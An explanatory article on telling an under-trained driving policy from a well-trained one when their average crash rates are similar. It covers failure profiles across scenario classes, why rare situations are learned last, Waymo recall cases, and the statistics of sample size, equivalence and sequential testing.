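# Telling an under-trained policy from a well-trained one when their average crash rates are similar

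## What is being compared, and what would count as a difference

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A simulated car observes things such as its own speed, the lane ahead and the positions of nearby vehicles, and its actions are steering, throttle and brake. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Developers often summarize a policy by its average crash rate, the share of test episodes that end in a crash, which is easy to compute and compare. But two policies with the same average can fail in different situations, so the crash rate alone may not distinguish a policy whose training stopped early from one that was fully trained.

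### How a driving policy learns

The most direct way to train a driving policy is imitation. Engineers collect recordings of people driving and adjust the policy's parameters until, given what the driver saw, it does roughly what the driver did. Behaviour cloning is the simplest version. The policy learns only from situations in the recordings, however, and competent drivers seldom get close to a crash. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a cloned policy came up behind a car that was slowing to a stop, kept to its plan of driving straight ahead, and hit the car. The paper's explanation is that the training data contained too few of the moments before such a stop for the policy to learn to brake and steer around the car.

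Reinforcement learning trains a policy without copying human driving. As the policy drives, the training program rewards it for reaching its goal and penalises it for hitting something or leaving the road, then adjusts its parameters to make actions with good consequences more likely. Much of the work on driving uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small so that one unlucky batch of experience cannot undo what the policy already does well. Training takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads, so nearly all of it happens in simulators.

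Self-play is reinforcement learning in which every car draws its action from the same policy, given that car's own view of the road, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), one policy drove up to 64 road users per scenario, in batches of 800 scenarios, with a fresh set every 2 million steps, where a step is one round of observing and acting. Because the policy also drives the surrounding traffic, that traffic is clumsy early in training and becomes more competent as the policy improves. A policy from early in a run may therefore have picked up habits that suit traffic it will never meet again.

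The two policies being compared are often an early and a late checkpoint from one training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at a known point in training.

### From episodes to a crash rate

A scenario is a starting situation that a tester can run repeatedly. It specifies the road, the other road users and the goal. Each run is called an episode. At each time step, the simulator gives the policy an observation, applies the policy's action, moves everyone else and checks whether any two objects overlap. The episode ends when the policy crashes, succeeds or reaches a time limit. If the tester samples 1,000 scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in normal driving, runs each one once, and 30 episodes end in a crash, the average crash rate is 3%.

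That 3% depends on several choices, including which collisions to count. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), training on 50,000 maps instead of 10,000, with no human data in either case, cut the rate of all collisions from 9.0% to 7.6%. The rate of collisions that were the policy's own fault went from 3.2% to 3.8%, a change about as large as the margins of error. The second policy therefore looks safer if all collisions count, but not if only at-fault collisions do. Neither rate reflects severity, since a scrape and a wreck both count as one crash. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a policy called DrivoR hit things at 5.27 metres per second on average, and a variant, Gigapixel-DrivoR, at 1.95.

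Another is the traffic model, the rule that controls the other road users. A common one that takes little computation is log replay, in which the other cars repeat movements recorded on real roads whatever the tested car does. In *Argus* (2026), recorded cars ran into the back of a self-play policy's car in 147 test scenes, and in 13 after the policy was trained further on recorded scenes. The researchers treat these crashes as an artifact, because the recorded cars could not react when the tested car drove more slowly than the one in the recording. For this reason alone, a slow checkpoint will look worse than a fast one under log replay. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) had the same problem in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* when they simulated what a Waymo robotaxi would have done had its human operator not taken over. If the simulated car slows for a pedestrian and the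 recorded car behind it does not, the two overlap, although a real driver would probably have braked. They therefore gave the following driver a model of human reactions.

Caution also matters, because a policy that waits until the time limit rarely crashes but makes no progress. The self-play policy in *Argus* drove 105.9 km per infraction, compared with 11.6 km in the published results of a competing policy, but it reached fewer goals (8.68 per agent, compared with 11.21).

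A crash rate describes a policy in a particular test. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a result for Gigaflow, a self-play system, of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The nearly fourfold difference between Gigaflow and the American average doesn't show that Gigaflow drives more safely, because Gigaflow was tested on simulated roads among copies of itself, with a different definition of an incident. Comparing two checkpoints in the same test avoids most of these problems.

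### Under-trained and well-trained

A policy is under-trained if its training stopped while more of the same training would still have reduced its failures in some situations that matter. A well-trained policy comes from continuing the same training process until those failures stop falling. The most direct way to tell them apart is therefore to train the policy further and check whether those failures fall. This requires deciding which situations matter. For example, a policy that is still improving only at parking would not count as under-trained for motorway driving.

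"Well-trained" here is relative to the training process, so a well-trained policy can still drive badly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the policy trained without human data on 10 maps crashed in 46.6% of test episodes, compared with 10.1% with 1,000 maps. If the ten-map policy had learned all it could from those maps, it would count as well-trained but would still be too dangerous to use on a road. The fault would lie in the training process, and more of the same training would not help.

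The number of training steps puts the checkpoints within one run in order, but it doesn't show whether failures were still falling when the earlier checkpoint was saved. That depends on what the steps contained and how the training program used them. *Argus* follows one policy's score on a simulated driving test through self-play. The score rose from 25.2 to 57.4 by about 40 billion steps, which was about nine tenths of the eventual gain. It finished at 61.1, after the learning-rate decay, a phase in which the program makes smaller and smaller updates. We can't tell from the step count how much of the remaining gain came from extra steps and how much from the smaller updates. We also can't tell from the score whether the last few points were spread thinly over all kinds of driving or came from one kind that the policy had been getting badly wrong. The second question matters more for judging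 whether a policy is under-trained.

Increasing one training input does not always lower the crash rate. Among the policies trained on 100 maps, the one with three hours of human demonstrations crashed in 25.5% of episodes and the one with thirty minutes in 22.4%. Step counts are also hard to compare between projects. When one policy drives 64 cars, a single tick of the simulator yields up to 64 decisions, which one team may log as 64 steps and another as one.

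### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether two policies "really differ" may be asking any of three things:

- Do the average crash rates differ?
- Do the failure profiles differ? A failure profile is a policy's crash probability in each scenario, or in each scenario class, meaning a group of scenarios that share a feature, such as merges in dense traffic.
- If the profiles differ, is the amount of training the cause?

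Two policies can have similar average crash rates but clearly different crash profiles, because extra crashes in dense merges can be offset by fewer crashes elsewhere. This makes an under-trained policy hard to spot, and a tester who compares only the averages will miss the difference.

Comparing average crash rates requires many episodes, with scenarios occurring at their normal frequencies. Comparing crash profiles requires testing both policies on the same scenarios. Waymo was already reusing scenarios in 2020, when Schwall and colleagues described adding events from the road to a library against which the company could test later software. Each policy also has to face each scenario more than once. Many policies and some traffic models act partly at random, so a single episode in which the early checkpoint crashes and the late one does not is weak evidence of a difference between them.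 A difference in profile is a difference in crash probabilities, so it should persist when the scenarios are run again.

To find out whether under-training causes a difference between two policies, a tester needs to compare policies that differ in the amount of training and little else. Two policies can also have different profiles because of a different random seed, a different reward or a change elsewhere in the software. A tester who finds that the early checkpoint crashes more in merges therefore can't conclude from that alone that under-training is the cause.

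### A good average beside a specific weakness

Waymo's robotaxis show that a deployed system can have a much lower average crash rate than human drivers and still have a particular weakness. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that were serious enough to report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The researchers had to judge from incident reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the exact figures are less certain than they look, but a few doubtful cases would not explain a gap this large. Waymo itself estimates that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes.

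In November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites the recall papers that followed, which list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

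Waymo had already recalled its freeway-capable cars that summer over the same weakness in construction zones. Its report to the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists six events in Phoenix in April and an episode on May 18 in which seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to freeways that month.

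According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents from October on involved a collision. They therefore add no crashes to a crash rate, however many miles it covers, and a tester would detect them only by counting entries into closed lanes as failures. California's condition for lifting the ban also concerns kinds of situation, since Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

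An earlier recall covered cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software had determined that they were in the bus's way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this began only with an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. Waymo finished deploying a fix that November, but most of the incidents now under federal review happened later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). At least one of the later incidents involved a remote human assistant. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted the assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated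 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

This is an example of a good average alongside a specific weakness, not of under-training. The comparison is between cars and people, not between early and late checkpoints, and the known causes of the weakness include a changed prediction method, misplaced priorities and a wrong answer from a person. Nothing in the record suggests that more of the same training would have fixed these problems.

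### The order of a check

A comparison of two policies best begins by testing whether their average crash rates are in fact similar, since this is the easiest test and the claim needs evidence. The tester then builds a scenario suite, a fixed collection of scenarios that includes situations where missing training would be likely to show, and compares the policies on each scenario. Because the suite contains only what its makers thought of, the tester next searches for further failures. If there are still too few crashes to separate the policies, behaviour short of a crash, such as late braking or a narrow gap, can supply evidence. The tester looks for a cause last, once a difference has held up.

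## How equal averages can hide different failures

An average crash rate is a weighted sum. Suppose a tester sorts the scenarios into classes so that every scenario belongs to exactly one. Let f be the frequency of a class, meaning its share of all episodes, and p the probability that a policy crashes in an episode of that class. With n classes, the average crash rate R is

R = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₙpₙ

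The frequencies describe the traffic and are the same for both policies. The crash probabilities make up the failure profile, which can differ between policies. Knowing the average crash rate R removes only one degree of freedom, so with three classes, two of the crash probabilities can still vary.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of an under-trained policy and a well-trained one, 98.9% of episodes are routine driving, 1% are merges in dense traffic, and in 0.1% a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle.

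| Scenario class | Share of episodes | Crash probability, under-trained | Crash probability, well-trained | Crashes per 100,000 episodes, under-trained | Crashes per 100,000 episodes, well-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine driving | 98.9% | 0.90% | 0.95% | 890 | 940 |
| Dense merges | 1% | 10% | 5% | 100 | 50 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 40% | 4% | 40 | 4 |
| All episodes | 100% | 1.03% | 0.99% | 1,030 | 994 |

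The averages differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, so a tester would need very many episodes to detect the difference. Yet the under-trained policy is ten times as likely to hit the pedestrian. Watching recordings of crashes would not help much either, because only four of every 100 crashes by the under-trained policy involve the pedestrian, and about 86 happen in routine driving.

### Dilution and offsetting

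Each class's contribution to the difference between the two average crash rates is its frequency times the difference in crash probability between the policies. The pedestrian adds 0.036 percentage points to the under-trained policy's average relative to the well-trained policy's, merges add 0.050, and routine driving subtracts 0.049.

The pedestrian class contributes little to the average crash rate because it is rare. A class can change the average by at most its share of episodes, so one that makes up 0.1% of episodes can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if one policy always crashes there and the other never does.

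The under-trained policy's crash probability is five percentage points higher in merges, but routine driving is about 99 times as common, so its 0.05-point advantage there cancels almost all of the difference. The averages would be exactly equal if the well-trained policy's routine crash probability were 0.987% instead of 0.95%.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports a near-tie between two policies with different network designs, Deep Sets and Transformer, which scored 30 and 29 on a set of routes in the CARLA simulator. The score combines the share of each route completed with a penalty for infractions. Deep Sets completed 56% on average and the Transformer 84%. Deep Sets left the road more than four times as often as the Transformer and hit other vehicles eight times as often, while the Transformer ran nearly twice as many red lights. The scoring rule was partly responsible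 for the near-tie. The researchers inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and estimated that in 84% of them the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, which CARLA penalises but their training did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of under-training, because the policies differed in design as well as experience (630 simulated years of driving for Deep Sets, 57 for the Transformer).

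A tie in average crash rates also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the two invented policies move to a district where 80% of episodes are routine, 15% are dense merges and 5% involve the pedestrian. If their crash probabilities in each class stay the same, the under-trained policy crashes in 4.2% of episodes and the well-trained one in 1.7%. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), a study of how a drone should avoid other aircraft, reports its risk ratios separately for each type of aircraft because the overall ratio depends on the mix of encounters. That ratio counts every simulated encounter equally, however common that type of aircraft is, so only the separate ratios can be applied to an airspace with different traffic.

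The formula treats the frequencies as fixed, which is right when the tester chooses the starting situations. But on a long drive, a policy's behaviour partly determines which situations it meets. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, model a drive as random movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They estimate the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers. A policy that drives faster than those people would spend a different share of its time in each state, so its average would change even if its crash probability in each state did not.

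### Why rare situations come last

An under-trained policy tends to be weakest in rare situations because it has had little practice in them. The self-play study described earlier used training batches of 800 scenarios. At the frequencies in the worked example, a batch would contain on average about 791 routine scenarios, eight dense merges and less than one pedestrian stepping out. About 45% of batches would contain no such pedestrian.

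Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events is a basic obstacle to making self-driving cars safe. The difficulty comes from a shortage of examples and from noise, which a 2022 draft of the paper describes mathematically.

Training adjusts a policy's parameters along a gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would change the policy's expected reward. The training program estimates this gradient by averaging the contributions of sampled episodes. Liu and Feng divide the samples into normal events and rare critical events, and assume that the contributions of the normal events average out to zero. Normal events then add only noise to the estimate. Let ρ be the share of critical events, and suppose that contributions are typically about as large in both groups. The variance of an estimate from all the samples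 is then at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that sets the normal contributions to zero. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, if critical events make up 0.1% of the samples, the program would need at least 1,000 times as many samples to get an equally precise estimate.

The assumption about normal events is strong. In the worked example, most crashes happen in routine driving, so the policy can clearly still learn from routine episodes. But the assumption is plausible for adjustments that matter only when a pedestrian appears, because routine episodes provide no information about them on average. The critical events must include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on the contrast between what worked and what failed.

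An experiment outside driving shows the order of learning directly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on an artificial problem made up of 500 subtasks, a few common and most of them rare. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The error on each subtask stayed level and then dropped sharply, at a different time for each one. The average error fell smoothly because it combined hundreds of these drops. With more training data, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest.

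Michaud and colleagues also offer a simple model in which the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is used. If driving followed that rule, a skill needed only for the pedestrian would take about ten times as many steps as one needed only for dense merges. Driving is unlikely to follow it exactly. In language models, they found that most predictions improved gradually as the models grew, as though each drew on several skills. Frequency also isn't the only influence on the order in which skills are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A policy might likewise have to learn to judge gaps and control its speed before it can learn to merge.

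The under-trained policy is worse in merges and with the pedestrian because those situations are rare. Rarity does not explain why the well-trained policy is slightly worse in routine driving, and real training would not necessarily have this effect. It could happen, for example, if a policy learns to slow down near places where a pedestrian might be hidden, and the cars behind run into it more often.

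*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares a policy trained without human data with one trained with ten minutes of it. Both collided in 1.0% of episodes when driving among copies of themselves. Among recorded human drivers, the policy with human data caused fewer collisions (1.4% of episodes, compared with 2.1%) but was in more collisions overall (3.9%, compared with 2.7%). Collisions that were not the policy's fault occurred in 2.5% of its episodes, compared with about 0.6% for the other policy. The paper describes its policies with human data as slower and more considerate, which would make them easier for a recorded car to hit from behind. The comparison shows that caution can lead to more collisions of this kind, but it doesn't show that longer training does, because the two policies differ in training method.

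### Many models behind one score

Even two policies with the same amount of training can have the same average crash rate but different weaknesses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The model it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. These models may behave differently in a stress test, which checks one particular kind of input.

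D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across copies of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on heavily degraded versions of the same photographs. On pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do well on the degraded ones.

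On average, two copies also gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary test photographs, even though they were right almost equally often. For the kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of things in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. Some of these disagreements are between two wrong answers, so the percentages don't measure differences in error rate.

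A larger model trained on far more images was more accurate, but its copies still differed more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images, much less than ResNet-50's, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, more than twice ResNet-50's.

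In the other experiment most relevant to safety, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal scans, again changing only the random starting values in the last phase of training. The versions' performance varied more on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Scores vary more by chance on a smaller test, and there were only 287 of those scans, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

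Pixelated photographs and unfamiliar cameras are outside the training data, whereas the pedestrian in the worked example appears in it at a frequency of 0.1%. The two cases are still similar, because a class that rare barely affects the average score. Training can therefore produce policies that behave very differently in that class but have similar averages.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained models to answer questions about pictures, pushing each one to use different visual clues. Three of the models gave the same answers on most of the data while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy cannot identify which model will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, extend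 the idea from classifiers to policies. They found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions but differed internally. A test confined to those states could not tell such policies apart, even if it compared them scenario by scenario.

Underspecification makes the cause of a weakness harder to find, because more training may not remove a weakness that came from an unlucky random seed. The 50 image classifiers had all finished training.

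### What a day of self-play left unsolved

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports error rates for a heavily trained policy. The researchers trained the policy for about a day on one graphics processor, then tested it on 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the policy controls all the vehicles. On average, 99.81% of the vehicles in a scene reached their goals, 0.44% collided with another vehicle, and 0.31% left the road.

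Easy cases lower even these figures. Many vehicles start beside their goals and only have to stay where they are. When the researchers left those vehicles out, the collision rate was 0.5% and the off-road rate 0.6%.

The policy looks much worse when scenes are counted instead of vehicles. In 896 of the 10,000 scenes, or about one in eleven, at least one vehicle collided, left the road or missed its goal. (The paper's discussion of limitations gives 862.) Almost all of these scenes contained a single failure, so the policy can still look nearly perfect per vehicle.

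The researchers concluded that errors were spread across scenarios, because scenes with more collisions did not tend to have more vehicles leaving the road (the correlation was 0.01). This is weak evidence for an even spread, because the correlation could also be close to zero if collisions were concentrated in crowded junctions and off-road errors in tight bends. And when a scene on the list usually contains one failure, scenes with a collision will rarely also have an off-road error, whatever caused either.

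The researchers examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each kind of error, about 50 apiece, and the failures seemed somewhat concentrated in certain kinds of scene. Roundabouts made up 15% of the worst scenes for collisions, although the paper describes them as rare in the data. Other collisions clustered at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes where one driver has to make room for another. Vehicles left the road most often where the layout was unusual or narrow, and large vehicles had particular difficulty. Because the worst scenes are a biased sample, they cannot be used to estimate the probability of a crash at a roundabout, but they can help a tester decide where to measure crash rates.

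The clearest weakness appeared when the researchers took 13 scenes that the policy had solved perfectly and moved the goals of all 27 vehicles behind them. Only 53.5% of vehicles reached their goals, and 10% collided. In the training data, about 0.7% of vehicles made a U-turn and 1.1% reversed, mostly to leave a parking space, so the policy had seen very few examples of the maneuvers it now needed. After another 15 minutes of training on those 13 scenes, every vehicle reached its goal. The network could evidently represent the skill but had not been trained on it enough. However, the researchers tested it on the same scenes they used for the extra training, so this does not show that it could turn around in other scenes.

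Failure rates were still falling slowly in the last four hours of the original training run, so even this policy was not quite well-trained.

### When equal averages do imply similar profiles

Offsetting is impossible if one policy is at least as good as the other in every class. No two contributions to the difference then have opposite signs, so they add up to zero only if each one is zero. Exactly equal averages would therefore mean identical crash probabilities in every class that occurs in the test.

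Measured averages are never exactly equal, and even a small gap between them can hide a large difference in rare situations. If one policy is at least as good as the other everywhere and their averages differ by d, their crash probabilities in a class of situations with frequency f can differ by as much as d divided by f. The gap in the worked example is about 0.037 percentage points. If no differences offset each other, a gap of that size would allow a difference of 0.037 points in routine driving, 3.7 points in merges and 37 points with the pedestrian.

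Profiles also have to match if every crash probability depends only on a single level of skill and falls as that level rises, because two policies with the same average then have the same skill. This is true in the model of Michaud and colleagues, where all networks learn the same skills in the same order and differ only in how many they have learned. Some methods of searching for failures similarly assume that weak and strong agents fail in the same places. Two checkpoints from one run are more likely to fit this assumption than two policies trained separately. Even in the Michaud model, however, an early checkpoint that lacked only the rarest skills would have an average very close to that of the final checkpoint.

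There is good evidence that crash rates on random and highly interactive scenes move together when policies differ greatly in ability. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares policies trained with 30 minutes of human data on different numbers of maps. Going from 10 maps to 50,000 cut the rate of at-fault collisions with recorded traffic from 14% to 0.7% on randomly chosen scenes, and from 34.6% to 2.6% on the 200 most interactive of 10,000 scenes. The average crash rate would be enough to choose between those two policies.

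The average is much less useful for choosing between policies with similar averages. The same study includes three policies trained on 50,000 maps with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human data. Their at-fault collision rates were 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.8% on the random scenes, and 2.6%, 2.8% and 2.1% on the harder, interactive ones. Ranking the policies by their average therefore reverses their order on the interactive scenes. These differences are within or close to the margins of error, so the reversal may be chance. But the averages give no reason to expect it, and the interactive scenes have little influence on them. At 2% of all scenes and a collision rate of 2.6%, they would account for only about 0.05 percentage points of a 0.7% average.

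## Testing whether the average crash rates are equal

Suppose a tester runs two policies for 1,000 episodes each and counts ten crashes for one and twelve for the other. The measured rates, 1.0% and 1.2%, are close, but counts this small could easily come from policies whose true rates are far apart. The comparison depends mostly on the 22 crashes, because the 1,978 episodes without a crash add little information.

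### What a few crashes can establish

The simplest case is a test with no crashes at all. If a policy crashes with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent, it gets through n episodes without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would produce such a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 100 episodes without a crash, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule of three gives 3%.

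A hundred clean episodes are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that crashes 1% of the time would get through them without a crash 37% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to make AI models produce harmful output. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials. Clean results are even less informative at lower rates. A run of 520 clean trials is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart.

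In Waymo's early road data, Schwall and colleagues found no road departures, rollovers or collisions with fixed objects in 6.1 million miles, nearly all driven in 2019 with a human operator on board. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about one per 2 million miles. These crashes make up 20% of human crashes on similar roads. At the average American crash rate given earlier, human drivers would have had two or three over the same distance, so zero crashes alone doesn't establish a large advantage for Waymo.

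When a test produces crashes, the tester can calculate an exact 95% confidence interval for the crash rate. The lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval is 0.48% to 1.83% for ten crashes in 1,000 episodes, and 0.81% to 1.21% for 100 crashes in 10,000 episodes. The textbook formula, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is inaccurate for small counts. For the ten crashes it gives 0.38% to 1.62%, which is too low at both ends, and for zero crashes it gives an interval of zero width.

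### How many episodes it takes to find a difference

Before testing for a difference, the tester chooses a significance level and a power. A 5% significance level means policies with equal crash rates will appear to differ in 5% of tests. A power of 80% means the test will detect a true difference of a stated size 80% of the time.

With n episodes per policy and true crash rates p₁ and p₂, the measured difference has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. The test declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

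n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For crash rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, the first factor is 7.85, the bracket is 0.0218 and the squared gap is 0.000004, so each policy needs about 43,000 episodes. The tester would expect about 430 crashes from the first policy and 510 from the second.

| Crash rates | Episodes per policy |
|---|---|
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
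| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | 430,000 |
| 1.03% and 0.99% (the worked example) | 1.2 million |

Halving the gap between the crash rates roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. If both rates fall tenfold and keep the same ratio, the number rises tenfold. The worked example uses the unrounded gap of 0.0366 percentage points, and rounding it to 0.04 would lower the number of episodes to about 980,000.

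With 1,000 episodes per policy, the test would detect the difference between crash rates of 1.0% and 1.2% only about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would find a difference between two equal rates. It would miss even a doubling from 1% to 2% more than half the time. With 10,000 episodes per policy, the number of scenes in the self-play test described earlier, it would have an 80% chance of distinguishing 1.0% from about 1.4%.

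### Showing that two rates are close

Failing to find a significant difference between two crash rates does not by itself support the claim that they are equal, a general point made in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*. With ten and twelve crashes in 1,000 episodes each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +1.1 percentage points, so the second policy could be safer than the first or could crash about twice as often. Shorter tests are less likely to detect a difference, so if a non-significant result counted as evidence of equality, running fewer episodes would make equality easier to show.

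*AETHER* (2026) ran four driving policies in the same scenes with log replay and with traffic that reacts, using about 165 pairs of episodes per policy. At-fault collisions were slightly more common with reactive traffic for all four policies, but every 95% interval for the change included zero. For UniAD, one of the policies, the interval ran from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 12, which is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. The same episodes were enough to establish that collisions where the policy was not at fault fell by about 28 points overall, because that effect was much larger.

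To show that two crash rates are close, the tester needs an equivalence test, which assumes that the rates differ meaningfully and looks for evidence against that assumption. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method, described in *Equivalence Tests*, is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the difference is −δ or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is +δ or higher. The tester concludes that the rates are equivalent only after rejecting both hypotheses. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* explains that, with each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

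If both policies have the same true crash rate p, an equivalence test with 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.28 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, since both have to succeed. With crash rates of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this comes to about 42,000 episodes per policy. A test of 1,000 episodes per policy could not show that the rates are equal to within the margin and would leave the question open, because its 90% interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the measured difference.

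The policies in the worked example aren't exactly equal, so the tester needs slightly more episodes, about 49,000 per policy. With 2 million episodes per policy, the tester would probably find both that the crash rates differ significantly and that they are equivalent within 0.2 points. Both findings can be true because the difference is real but smaller than the margin.

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who already knows the result can pick a margin wide enough for the policies to pass. A margin of 0.2 points still allows a 20-point difference in dense merges, even if no differences offset each other. Limiting that difference to 5 points would require a margin of 0.05 points and about 680,000 episodes per policy.

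### Stopping early

A tester rarely knows the gap between the crash rates in advance, so they may run some episodes, test for a difference, and run more if the result is unclear. Each extra test raises the probability of a false alarm. If two policies have equal crash rates and the tester applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, that probability is about 14%. A sequential test uses stricter thresholds to keep it at 5% across all the points combined.

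Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing robot policies, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Each trial takes staff time and ends in success or failure. The null hypothesis is that the new policy's success rate is no higher than the old one's, and the alternative is that it is higher. A two-way version can also conclude that the new policy is worse. The tester sets the acceptable false-alarm probability α and the maximum number of trials N before starting.

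After n trials of each policy, the evidence consists of n and the two success counts. STEP assigns a decision to every combination of these numbers: declare the new policy better, declare it worse, or continue. A computer works out the decisions before the first trial:

1. It spreads α evenly over the trials. With α at 5% and N at 500, the test can use up another 0.01 percentage points of false-alarm probability at each trial.
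2. It considers cases in which the two policies have the same success rate, since these are the hardest to tell from a real improvement. For about 100 values of that rate, it calculates how likely the test is to reach each combination of counts without having stopped.
3. It marks as many combinations as possible for stopping, while keeping the accumulated false-alarm probability within the limit for every one of those rates.

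The researchers simulated 45 pairs of success rates between 5% and 95%, at least 10 percentage points apart, with up to 500 trials per policy. STEP kept the false alarm rate within the 5% limit. Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials, exceeded the limit when they applied it repeatedly as results came in.

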